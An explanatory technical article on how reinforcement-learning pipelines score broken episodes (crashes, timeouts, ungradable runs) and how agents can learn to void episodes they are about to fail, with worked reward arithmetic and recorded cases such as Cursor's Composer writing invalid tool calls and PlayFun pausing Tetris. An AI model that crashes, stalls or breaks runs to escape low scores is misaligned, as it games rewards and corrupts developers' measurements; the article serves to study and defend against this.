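# Agents that void their own failing episodes: discarding, failing or estimating broken runs in training and evaluation

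## How an episode ends, and three rules for one that breaks

Developers train and test AI agents by having them attempt tasks many times and scoring each attempt. Most of these agents are language models that use tools to read files and run commands, choosing each command based on the output of the last. Most attempts end with a score, but some end without one because the machine crashed, the time ran out or the grading went wrong, and developers then need a rule for what to record. That rule can change what an agent learns. If it penalizes a broken attempt less than a failed one, an agent that is about to fail does better by breaking the attempt.

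Suppose a coding agent has an hour to fix a bug in a software project. It works inside a container, an isolated computing environment with its own files and a memory limit. The agent writes a fix that is wrong and would fail the hidden tests that decide its score. Before the tests run, the agent starts a command that needs more memory than the limit allows, and the operating system kills the container, so there are no test results. The developers can record a failure, leave the attempt out, or record their best estimate of how it would have ended.

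Cases like this are common enough to need a policy. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in containers that were killed as soon as they exceeded their allotted resources. Its *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an infrastructure error rate of 5.8% with this limit and 0.5% with no cap. Such failures can be more common in training. In an audit of early training attempts, the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) found that roughly 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox (the isolated environment) rather than the model; repairs later brought the error rate below 1%. Developers have to write the rule into the code beforehand because nobody can check each case by hand. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a training run of 259,200 attempts.

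### Episodes, rewards and advantages

Reinforcement learning trains a system by reward. The system acts, receives a number that reflects how well it did, and becomes more likely to act in the ways that earned high numbers. One attempt at a task is an episode, often called a run or rollout. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used open-source library that connects agents to tasks. In this library, an episode begins when the "reset" command puts the task in its starting state. Each "step" command then carries out one action and returns an observation and a reward. For a language model, Pu and colleagues write the episode as o = (a₁, e₁, a₂, e₂, …), where the agent's text and code (a) alternate with the environment's replies (e).

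The agent's policy, π(a | s), is the probability that it takes action a in situation s. A reward rₜ may arrive at any step t. The return is the sum of these rewards, R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this formula for agents in sandboxes. Coding agents often get only one reward, at the end of the episode. In Pu and colleagues' main experiment, that reward is 1 if every hidden test passes and 0 otherwise.

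A raw reward is hard to interpret alone, because an agent can learn more from passing a task it nearly always fails than from passing an easy one. Training methods therefore subtract a baseline b, the average reward expected on that task, from the reward R. The difference is the advantage, A = R − b.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, introduced group-relative training, which needs little computation to get its baseline. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and their average reward serves as the baseline. In the simplest version, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) sets out, the advantage of attempt i is Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ). The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt out of four passes, the average is 0.25, the pass has an advantage of 0.75 and each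 failure has one of −0.25. The update then makes the actions in the passing attempt more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. Because the attempts share an average, the reward that developers record for one broken attempt changes the advantage of all the others.

### Termination, truncation, crash and invalid run

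Gymnasium distinguishes two ways for an episode to end. Termination happens when the agent reaches a state that ends the episode, such as a robot having fallen or a game being lost. No reward can follow, so an algorithm that estimates future reward sets it to zero from there on. Truncation happens when a limit on steps or time, set by whoever runs the episode, stops it early. The episode could have continued, so the algorithm should still count the reward that might have followed.

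Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car race in which the agent must complete n laps as fast as possible. If the last step is labelled a termination, the agent should optimise for exactly n laps, even if the car crosses the line at an angle that would put it into the wall a second later, because nothing after the finish counts. If the same step is labelled a truncation, training pushes the agent to drive as if the race continued, so it drives more safely near the end and loses some time over the n laps.

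Programmers often got this wrong. Before version 0.26, the library, then named Gym, returned a single signal, "done", for both endings and recorded the difference in a separate field. In July 2022, the Farama Foundation, which maintains the library, checked the top four search results for tutorials on one popular algorithm. Only one handled the two endings correctly, according to its *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*.

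According to Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, reaching a time limit is a termination if the limit is part of the task, in which case the agent needs to see how much time remains. It is a truncation if the limit comes from outside the task and the agent doesn't know about it. The coding agent's one-hour limit could be either. Running out of time is arguably a way of failing the task if the instructions mention the limit and the agent can check a clock, but it is a truncation if the limit exists only to free up machines.

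A container that crashes because it runs out of memory fits neither definition well, since the task had not reached its own end and no one had chosen that moment as a cut-off. Crashes also vary in how much they stop. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes an evaluation tool called Inspect, and UK AISI's *Handling Errors* distinguishes two cases. After an error such as a sandbox failure, the program closes normally and keeps the finished attempts. If the whole evaluation process stops suddenly, the log is left incomplete.

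An episode can also run to its end and still be invalid because it can't be reliably judged. Some evaluations use a second language model as grader, and its verdict may be unreadable. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, an unreadable answer from the model under test counts as incorrect, while an unreadable verdict from the grader leaves the attempt unscored. The term "broken episode" covers truncated, crashed and invalid episodes, which all lack an ordinary final score.

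### The three rules and where they act

Under the discard rule, developers annul a broken episode by leaving it out of the training update or the score, and they sometimes run the task again. Under the failure rule, they give it the score of a failed episode, or a lower one. Under the estimate rule, they give it an estimate of the score it would have had without the break. The behavior each rule rewards depends on details of the arithmetic, in particular on where in the training or evaluation pipeline the rule is applied.

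The failure rule sets the reward for a broken run, which can be lower than the reward for a run that finishes but fails. When Pu and colleagues trained an agent to repair real software, they gave −0.2 to an attempt that crashed, timed out or produced no usable patch, and 0 to an attempt whose patch failed the tests.

In training, the discard rule acts through the loss mask, a row of ones and zeros that multiplies each piece of text's contribution to the update. Developers routinely use the mask to keep the environment's replies out of training, since the agent didn't write them. Setting the whole row to zero removes the episode from the update, but the episode may still count in the group average. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains a web-research agent, masks every attempt that hits the limit on tokens or turns but keeps a reward of −0.2 for it in the average. The masked attempt lowers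 this baseline and so raises the advantage of the other attempts in its group, while its own actions go uncorrected. *ClawGym II* (2026) avoids this effect for explicit sandbox failures by excluding them from both the average and the update. *iCoder-27B* (2026) does the same with attempts that the system cannot judge. It also retries after errors on a closed list of system faults and attributes any other failure to the agent's answer.

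The estimate rule also supplies a number, but takes it from a learned prediction. The algorithm replaces the missing future reward with γV(s′), the discounted value it predicts for the last state reached, which is called bootstrapping. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) bootstraps when a supervising expert stops the agent, so that the state after the stop still enters the update.

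An evaluation doesn't update the model, so the rules change the denominator of a score instead. UK AISI gives an example with four attempts: one correct, one incorrect, one that hit an error and one whose grade was unreadable. If the evaluation continues after the error, Inspect leaves out the last two, and accuracy is 1/2. Developers can also turn on an option that scores an attempt on the state it had reached when the error occurred. If that partial state is incorrect, accuracy drops to 1/3. Counting both the errored attempt and the one with the unreadable grade as failures would make it 1/4.

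A single project may use more than one rule. When memory runs out in their main experiment, Pu and colleagues choose the rule according to which episode was using the memory. If an episode exhausted its own budget, it gets 0, the same as a wrong answer. If the system killed its worker process while a neighbouring episode was taking up the memory, they drop the episode before computing the group average. The coding agent with the wrong fix would get a 0 under this scheme. Pu and colleagues concede that their way of deciding which episode was responsible is a heuristic, and that they know of no way to make it exact for an agent that runs arbitrary code.

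### Voiding

An agent voids an episode when its behaviour turns one heading for failure into a broken one, whether or not it intends to. The agent has to cause the breakage, so a run that crashes because of a neighbour's memory use doesn't count. The episode must also have been heading for failure, which nobody observes directly because the breakage removed the evidence. Aggregate figures help somewhat. When Anthropic raised the resource ceiling to three times the specification, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% while scores stayed within the noise, and most of the tasks that had crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway. Broken runs and failing runs can therefore overlap heavily without any agent trying to break anything. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the sandbox system DeepSeek uses for training, also reports infrastructure failures caused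 by ordinary commands and mistakes.

We can grade voiding by how the behaviour came about. The mildest grade is drift. An agent has a habit that breaks runs, such as launching enormous test suites, and training fails to correct it because the discard rule removes the episodes that the habit broke. Even if nothing favours the habit, it can persist, or change as a side effect of what the agent learns from other episodes.

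A learned exploit is a habit that training has strengthened because it increases reward. This is a form of reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines as discovering an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, through a flaw in the reward itself or a gap in the environment's constraints. Voiding can exploit both, since it needs a rule that scores a blank above a failure and a container the agent can crash. The agent doesn't need to understand the exploit. Even when developers mask every broken run, training can strengthen a habit that tends to break failing runs and leave passing ones intact, because in the runs that remain, the habit appears mostly alongside success.

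To break a run deliberately, the agent must also work out that it is about to fail and break the run for that reason. The most direct evidence would be the agent's written reasoning. *Tmax* (2026), on training agents to work in a terminal, shows what such evidence can look like, though for a different offence. The task was to attack a cipher, and the agent took the secret key from the cipher's code. In its reasoning, it described this as cheating and wrote that it needed to fix it. It submitted the solution anyway, and the attempt scored 0.

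That agent was trying to fake a pass, which leaves a different record from voiding. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists the known methods in coding tasks: altering or deleting tests, writing code that treats the test inputs as special cases, and exiting early with a success status. When these work, a failure is recorded as a 1, whereas voiding records it as a blank, whose value depends entirely on how the developers treat blanks. But the same behaviour can lead to either result. During the development of *iCoder-27B*, a test program that stopped without an explicit positive verdict at first counted as a pass, because the grading code treated the absence of a failure message as proof that the solution worked. With a stricter grader, the same silent exit would have counted as a failure or a blank, depending on the rule in force.

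## What each rule rewards, worked out with numbers

An agent gains by voiding an episode when the rule for broken episodes gives it more credit than it could expect from continuing. Two small examples with invented numbers show how much credit each rule gives. In one, an agent that knows what to expect from continuing makes a single choice. In the other, the agent doesn't know this, and training makes some of its habits more common than others.

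### One choice: go on or void

Suppose a coding agent is partway through an episode and expects to succeed with probability p. A success scores 1 and a failure 0, so the expected score from continuing is p. The agent can also void the episode, for instance by running the container out of memory.

Under the failure rule, a voided episode scores 0, or less if the developers add a penalty. Since p is never below 0, voiding never beats going on unless going on loses points. Suppose the developers deduct points for every command the agent runs, and finishing would mean a deduction of 0.3. An agent with p = 0.2 then expects −0.1 from going on and would do better by crashing. Scoring crashes at −0.2, as Pu and colleagues did, would make going on the better choice again.

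Under the estimate rule, voiding raises the agent's expected score whenever the estimate exceeds p. An accurate estimator with all the agent's information would always return p, so the agent would gain nothing by voiding. But the agent may have just noticed that its fix is wrong, while the estimator has only the agent's 50% success rate on such tasks. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and the estimate is always 0.5. By voiding every episode where p is 0.2, the agent raises its average recorded score from 0.5 to 0.65, although it completes fewer tasks. The estimate is right on average, but the agent gains by voiding when the estimate is too high and continuing when it is too low.

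The discard rule takes slightly more work. Suppose the developers annul a broken episode and run the task again, and each rerun costs the agent c. Let V be the value of voiding. An agent that voids pays c and starts afresh. Partway through the new attempt it learns its new p, and it can then go on, which is worth p, or void again, which is worth V. So

V = E[max(p, V)] − c,

where E is the average over the values of p that a fresh attempt might have. Rearranging gives

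E[max(p − V, 0)] = c.

The left side is the average amount by which a fresh attempt exceeds V, counting an attempt that falls short as zero. The agent should void the episode whenever its current p is below V.

Economists use the same equation for a search problem called Pandora's box, in which someone pays to open boxes of unknown prizes and keeps one prize. According to *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), Weitzman proved that the best strategy gives each box a "reservation value", which solves this equation for that box's cost and prizes. The searcher opens boxes in descending order of reservation value and stops when the best prize so far exceeds the reservation values of all the boxes left. In the survey's example, the box to open first has a lower average prize and a higher cost than its rival, but its prizes vary more, which gives it a better chance of an unusually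 good one. For the same reason, free reruns are worth most on tasks where an agent's attempts vary a lot, and nothing where every attempt has the same p.

If p is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, half of fresh attempts have p above V, by 0.8 − V, so the equation becomes (0.8 − V)/2 = c, or V = 0.8 − 2c. When c = 0, V is 0.8, and the agent voids every attempt with p = 0.2 until it gets one with p = 0.8. This raises the reported score from 0.5 to 0.8. But only half the attempts it starts get a score, and 80% of those succeed, so successes per attempt started fall from 0.5 to 0.4.

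A cost of 0.1 lowers V to 0.6, still well above 0.2, so the agent keeps voiding. It averages one rerun per scored episode, which leaves it with 0.7 after costs. At c = 0.3, V falls to 0.2 and the agent no longer gains by voiding.

The 0.2-or-0.8 case is favorable to the developers, because the agent has no reason to void a 0.8 attempt. If p were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, V would be 1 − √(2c). With c = 0.02, the agent would void four attempts in five and report a score of 0.9, with 0.18 successes per attempt started. A cap on reruns limits the inflation of the score but doesn't remove it. In the 0.2-or-0.8 case, one free rerun raises the reported score to 0.65 and two raise it to 0.725.

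However much machine time a rerun uses, the agent's penalty c is zero unless the developers subtract something from its reward. The same problem can arise without reruns. If the developers drop broken episodes and average the rest, an agent that voids every attempt scoring 0.2 again has a reported average of 0.8.

### Three behaviours under a loss mask

Training can favour voiding even if the agent makes no such calculation. Suppose that on some task an agent succeeds with probability 0.2, fails with probability 0.6 and voids the episode with probability 0.2. Each update shifts these probabilities according to each behaviour's advantage.

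The arithmetic is simplest for the natural policy gradient, an update that measures its steps by how much they change the agent's probabilities and not by how much they change its internal parameters. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) gives the effect of one step as

log(new probability / old probability) = ηA − log Z,

where A is the advantage, η is the step size and Z is a factor that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the advantages average zero and the steps are small, log Z is negligible, and the log-probability of each behaviour grows at the rate of its advantage. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) identifies this update with "multiplicative weights", a classical method in online learning. It is also the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which, as Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, explain,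 a strategy spreads in a population according to how far its payoff exceeds the average.

Under the discard rule, the baseline is the average over scored runs, 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. A successful run has an advantage of 0.75, a failed run has −0.25, and the mask sets a voided run's advantage to zero. Under the other rules, a voided run also gets a score, which is included in the baseline.

| Rule for a voided episode | Baseline | Succeed | Fail | Void |
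|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard: masked, baseline over scored runs | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Failure: scored 0 | 0.20 | +0.80 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Failure: scored −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Estimate of 0.5 | 0.30 | +0.70 | −0.30 | +0.20 |
| Estimate of 0.05 | 0.21 | +0.79 | −0.21 | −0.16 |

Masking a voided episode has the same effect as giving it the average score of the other episodes. If voiding earned 0.25, the overall average would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.25, and all three advantages would match those in the discard row. This holds for any probabilities, because adding an average to the numbers it came from leaves it unchanged. The discard rule therefore in effect assigns every broken episode the same estimate, regardless of how badly it was going. Training under this rule penalizes failure but neither rewards nor penalizes voiding directly.

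When an episode is already going badly, the relevant choice is between voiding and failing. The odds of voiding rather than failing change at a rate equal to the difference between their advantages, and the baseline cancels out. The odds grow at a rate of 0.25 under the mask, stay constant if a void scores 0, and shrink at a rate of 1 if a void scores −1. The estimate of 0.05 makes voiding rarer overall but still moves the odds slightly towards voiding, because 0.05 is more than a failure scores. The −1 penalty also lowers the baseline to 0, so for the moment training doesn't discourage ordinary failures.

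As training continues under the mask, voiding stays at 20% of attempts while success replaces failure. The agent ends up succeeding in 80% of the attempts it starts, and the reported score approaches 100%. If a void scores 0, voiding and failure both die out. With an estimate fixed at 0.5, voiding rises to about 22%, then shrinks once the average reward passes 0.5. It shrinks only if the agent has a behaviour that succeeds. On a task the agent never solves, voiding takes over because the estimate of 0.5 is the highest reward it can get.

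The details of the mask also matter, because masking an episode has the same effect as giving it a reward equal to the baseline. With our probabilities, SynPlanResearch-R1's score of −0.2 for masked attempts would lower the baseline to 0.16. The odds of voiding rather than failing would then grow at a rate of 0.16 instead of 0.25. Under Pu and colleagues' rule, the same −0.2 enters the update, so the odds would shrink at a rate of 0.2.

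### When the masked behaviour spreads anyway

The mask holds voiding steady only under the natural gradient. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each option and converts the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. The plain gradient acts on the logits, and Hennes and colleagues show that it multiplies each behaviour's push by the behaviour's current probability. With A as the advantage and π as the probability, the share of behaviour a changes at the rate

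π(a) × [π(a)A(a) − Σ π(b)²A(b)],

where the sum runs over all behaviours b. For the masked behaviour A is zero, so only the sum counts. Here it is 0.04 × 0.75 − 0.36 × 0.25 = −0.06, and voiding gains 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.012 per unit of training. Failure loses 0.054 and success gains only 0.042. The rest goes to voiding, although nothing in the update concerns it. In general, the masked behaviour gains while failures outnumber successes and loses ground once successes are in the majority. It therefore spreads on hard tasks, where the agent has the most failures to escape from.

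Hennes and colleagues observed a related effect in a game of matching pennies with an added option to forfeit the round, which always loses. When the opponent switched strategy 40% of the way through the game, the agent's favourite action began to lose, and the plain gradient moved some probability to forfeiting as well as to the winning action. An algorithm that followed the replicator equation kept reducing the probability of forfeiting.

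So far each behaviour has had a single outcome. A habit that breaks mainly failing runs has mixed outcomes. An agent can still learn this exploit under a mask, and it spreads even with the natural gradient. Suppose half of an agent's attempts use a modest test suite, and succeed or fail with equal probability. The other half use an enormous suite. They succeed just as often, but half of the attempts that would have failed run out of memory first, so 50% succeed, 25% fail and 25% are void. The average over all scored runs is 0.5/0.875, or about 0.57. Under the mask, the enormous suite then has an average advantage of +0.07 and the modest one −0.07. Training therefore makes the enormous suite more common, even though the agent is no better at the task when using it.

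If the failure rule scored those voids 0, both habits would earn 0.5 and neither would spread. The mask also neither rewards nor penalizes a habit that breaks runs at random, since each lost run earns the average it would have earned anyway. Such a habit can therefore become more or less common by chance under the mask, but the failure rule would penalize it for turning successes into failures.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a general formula for habits of this kind. They call any measurable property of a model's outputs a trait, and they show that an update changes the average level of a trait by

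ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where s is how strongly an output shows the trait and ω is the factor by which the update multiplies that output's probability. This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology, without a second term that vanishes if an output's trait score stays fixed. A trait spreads if it tends to appear in the outputs that training makes more likely, whether or not it helped to earn the reward. The enormous test suite is such a trait. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, the team rewarded only the quality of the action. Traits that correlated with quality rose, those that correlated negatively fell, and a trait that no action showed could not change at all. So an agent has to break some runs, for whatever reason, before training can select for breaking them.

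They also tested the formula on a small language model solving multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The formula closely tracked changes in the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a similar framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

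These models all treat an agent as a mixture of fixed behaviours whose proportions change. This is a strong simplification, but it roughly holds for some language models built for the purpose. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer as "Alice" or "Bob" about equally often. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. The team then rewarded only correct answers to A questions. The model became Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, even though they differed from A questions only in their label. Ordinary agents don't divide so neatly into components, so the rates in our table are a better guide to the direction of change than to its speed. Experiments on truncated runs test that direction more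 directly.

### The price of ending when there is no rule

Suppose the developers have written no rule for broken episodes, and a crash ends the episode. The crash then counts as a termination, and the agent receives zero reward from that point on. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this convention as moving the agent into an absorbing state, which it can never leave and which yields no reward. Whether crashing benefits the agent depends on the reward it would otherwise have received.

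Suppose a coding agent loses 0.01 for every command, has 40 commands left and has a 20% chance of a final reward of 1. Its expected return from continuing is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so it gains by ending the episode now. If it instead earned 0.01 per command and had 100 commands left, stalling until the limit would earn as much as the final reward. Its best plan would be to prepare the solution and submit it with the last command. In a task without a time limit, a penalty of 1 per step forever adds up to −100 at a discount factor γ of 0.99, so an agent would accept any smaller loss to escape it.

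If every episode had the same length, adding a constant to each step's reward would not change how behaviours rank, because every total would shift by the same amount. When the agent can affect the length, the constant changes the value of each additional step, while ending the episode is still worth zero.

Pardo and colleagues built small tasks that make these incentives easy to see. In one, an agent on a grid has three steps to reach one of two goals, worth 50 and 20 points. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and standing still carries none. An agent that knew how much time remained learned to stand still whenever both goals were out of reach. In another task, the agent can jump into a trap for a reward of 1, but then receives a penalty of 1 at every step. Its best plan is to wait and jump just before the time limit, because the episode ends before the penalties build up. A crash can also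 spare an agent later penalties once it has collected its reward.

The sign of the reward can even be enough to solve a task. The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations, gives two standard examples. In CartPole, the episode ends when a pole falls over, so an agent that receives any positive reward per step learns to keep the pole up. In MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so an agent that receives any negative reward per step learns to get there. An algorithm that happens to favour the right sign can therefore perform well when it has learned very little about the task. By default, the library blocks several of its algorithms from training on variable-length episodes, and it recommends fixed-length ones.

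Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a theoretical version of this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. Under some of these hypotheses, the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning it receives no further observations and takes no further actions.

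Their first result is that an agent that maximises reward behaves as though death were an absorbing state with reward 0, even if nobody chose that value. To prove this, they add such a state to the environment and give it the missing probability. Every new term in the agent's expected reward is then multiplied by zero, so the total doesn't change.

The paper then considers an agent that knows its environment and has an action that leads to certain death. If rewards are never negative and some other action has a value above zero, the agent avoids death. If all rewards are negative, it takes the fatal action at once. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use this as a safeguard, since an agent with negative rewards would shut itself down once it was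 capable enough. They add that such an agent would itself be a safety risk. In training, the effect is unwelcome because a per-step penalty meant to save computing time also makes crashing more attractive.

An agent that has to learn about its environment never observes its own death, so each step it survives counts as evidence that the environment is safe. Suppose the true risk is 10% per step. After 20 steps, the agent's odds on the risky hypothesis, against an otherwise identical safe one, have fallen to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of their initial value. Discarding broken episodes leaves a similar gap in the training data, because only the surviving runs remain.

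In a later paper, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) dispute the interpretation of the shortfall as death, writing that they know of no strong argument for it. The missing probability may only mean that a hypothesis has stopped making predictions, leaving the agent ignorant of what comes next. They consider filling the gap with the worst possible continuation, and also discuss rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. These options correspond closely to the three rules for broken episodes. Treating the gap as death is the failure rule, filling it with the worst continuation is an estimate rule, and rescaling is the discard rule.

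In Wyeth and Hutter's example of a "perilous" environment, the agent's best policy depends on how it treats an ending. At each step it chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky one with a reward of 2 but an even chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ, so always playing safe is worth 1. If ending means zero reward from then on, Wyeth and Hutter calculate that always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. By our calculation, it takes the risk under the other two rules. If it assumes it will receive the environment's lowest reward, 1 per step, after the ending, the risky policy is worth 4/3. If it rescales the probabilities, the chance of ending drops out of the calculation and the risky policy is worth 2.

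## Recorded cases of agents ending, stalling or crashing their episodes

The older accounts of agents voiding their episodes concern evolved programs and game-playing agents. The most direct account of a language model doing this comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Its model learned to break its runs while the company was discarding broken ones. The account is fairly good evidence that the model learned an exploit, but only weak evidence that it acted deliberately.

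### Evolved programs that crashed or stalled

In *Using Genetically Optimized Artificial Intelligence to improve Gameplaying Fun for Strategical Games*, Salge, Lipski and colleagues (2008) describe evolving computer players for Rise of Atlantis, a strategy game still in development, hoping that the players would expose flaws in its rules. They paired players at random and deleted the loser of each match until a population of 128 had shrunk to 32, then bred new players from the survivors. Several players evolved ways to crash the game. A crashed match apparently had no loser to delete, so a player that crashed the game survived the match just as a winner did.

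One of these crashes began when a player starved one of its heroes almost to death, which made the hero so inefficient that it hired a troop of zero people. The game removed troops when their headcount reached zero, but the next death took this troop's headcount to −1, so the game never removed it and later crashed when it tried to simulate a battle. These troops also produced food and gold every turn and could not die, so the trick may have spread partly because it helped players win.

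This is a learned exploit that took very little intelligence. Salge and colleagues tried three player designs. In the simplest, each unit acted on weighted motives such as hunger, fear and anger, with no overall plan. That design was best at finding bugs because it ran fastest and so played the most games.

An earlier program crashed its opponents instead. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs, including one from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin. Students entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, could request squares extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their record of the board to include the distant move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The tournament's failure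 rule penalized whichever program crashed, so it rewarded the network for causing the crash. The match was not voided, since it ended with a winner.

Two other cases in the collection involve stalling. In one, GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving patches, ran under a limit on processor time. It produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time and so never reached the limit. Lehman and colleagues don't give the sleeping programs' scores, so the case shows that evolution can get around a limit but doesn't establish that stalling scored higher than failing.

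In the other, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The test's inputs never changed, and the organisms evolved to recognize them and stop replicating, which let them pass. When Ofria randomized the inputs, the organisms began performing the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time. One that did so half the time had an even chance of passing. He succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

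These stories show that selection can produce such behaviour, but we can't use them to judge how common it is, because Lehman and colleagues chose the most striking of 90 submissions.

### Game players that paused or died

PlayFun, which the programmer Tom Murphy wrote in 2013, plays old Nintendo games without knowing their rules. It analyses a recording of a person playing to find places in the game's memory where values tend to rise as the person makes progress. It then tries many sequences of button presses in an emulator and keeps the ones that make those values rise.

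PlayFun was very bad at Tetris. It stacked pieces as fast as it could, probably because each piece immediately earned a few points, and it never completed a line. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it paused and never unpaused. The game had no result, and PlayFun's objective did not penalize leaving it unfinished.

In the game Bubble Bobble, pausing was more useful. Some memory values, such as the position in the background music, kept rising during a pause, so a paused game probably looked like modest progress. On its last life, PlayFun paused for about a thousand frames until a promising sequence came up, then resumed and killed three monsters. PlayFun could pause only because the human player had pressed the same button to start the game.

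The Tetris pause technically meets our definition of deliberate, because PlayFun simulated what would happen next and paused when the alternative was losing. But PlayFun was searching over button presses and had no representation of being evaluated, so the pause is little evidence of whether a trained agent would do the same. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of systems that satisfied an objective as written without achieving its purpose, includes a similar case from 2014. When PlayFun was about to lose a hockey game, it used a bug to make an opposing player vanish, which forced a draw. The list also includes a reimplementation of the Go program AlphaGo that learned to pass forever.

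The best-measured of the older cases comes from the Atari game Road Runner. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit that reinforcement learning agents were already known to find. The agent times its death so that it replays part of Level 1, where it scores better than on Level 2, which it would need a long time to learn. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes the agent as dying to avoid losing in Level 2, but in *Trial without Error* it dies because replaying Level 1 earns more points. The agent in the rerun example makes the same calculation, abandoning an attempt whenever a fresh one is worth more than continuing. The Road Runner exploit is learned, although dying is an ordinary part of the game.

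To stop these deaths, Saunders and colleagues had a person watch the agent for about four and a half hours and block every move that was about to kill it on Level 1. They then trained an image classifier to take over the blocking. Deaths were rare for a long time, but after 16 million frames the agent found a new version of the exploit, in which it ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The classifier presumably failed to recognize the danger because this position looked so different from its training examples. The team spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and retrained the classifier, which cut the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Without oversight, the rate was 0.005.

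They also tested a penalty without blocking. In Road Runner, they set the penalty for dying on Level 1 at 15,000 points more than the most an agent could earn in an episode, so dying was never worthwhile. Agents died much less often than without oversight, but the death rate did not appear to be heading to zero. In Pong, where they investigated the same pattern, the agent kept forgetting how bad the penalized outcome was and had to relearn it. Agents can therefore continue a behaviour even after a penalty removes the incentive for it.

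### Composer's broken tool calls

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on conversations with real users, whose reactions it converts into rewards. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a tool call, a request in a fixed format. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that Cursor at first discarded examples in which the tool call was invalid. Composer then learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks. Cursor fixed this by including the invalid calls in training as negative examples.

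Cursor's account describes a discard rule, an agent that broke its runs under that rule, and a switch to a failure rule in response. The model itself writes the malformed call, so Cursor did not have to rule out a machine fault. But the account is only one paragraph long and gives no rates, transcripts or comparison of the model before and after the fix.

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick and broke the calls "deliberately". AI Beat's commentary *the agent learns to dodge* (March 2026) disputes this, arguing that the model didn't "know" it was gaming anything. Composer broke calls selectively, on tasks it was likely to fail. This is the best evidence for intent, but simple training arithmetic produces the same pattern without it.

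Suppose an agent breaks 20% of its attempts on every task. On hard tasks it succeeds in 10% of attempts and fails in 70%, and on easy tasks it succeeds in 70% and fails in 10%. Under a loss mask and the plain policy gradient, the share of broken attempts at first grows by 0.0105 per unit of training on hard tasks and shrinks at the same rate on easy ones. If the agent can tell the two kinds of task apart, it will come to break mainly its attempts at hard tasks, without predicting a failure or reasoning about rewards. Cursor hasn't published its training algorithm in enough detail to show how closely this example matches it. Hard tasks may also need more complicated tool calls, which an agent would get wrong more often whatever the reward.

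Composer's broken calls count as a learned exploit, based on the developers' account. That account includes no evidence that the model foresaw its failures, so it doesn't show that the model voided episodes deliberately.

Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't be punished for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues write that editing rates would have fallen steeply if this had been left unchecked. They noticed it through monitoring and changed the reward. The effect is similar to breaking an episode, since the agent replaces a likely bad score with no score, but the conversation stays intact. This behavior is harder to correct than a malformed call because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so it could not count every question as a failure.

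### Language-model cases that look similar

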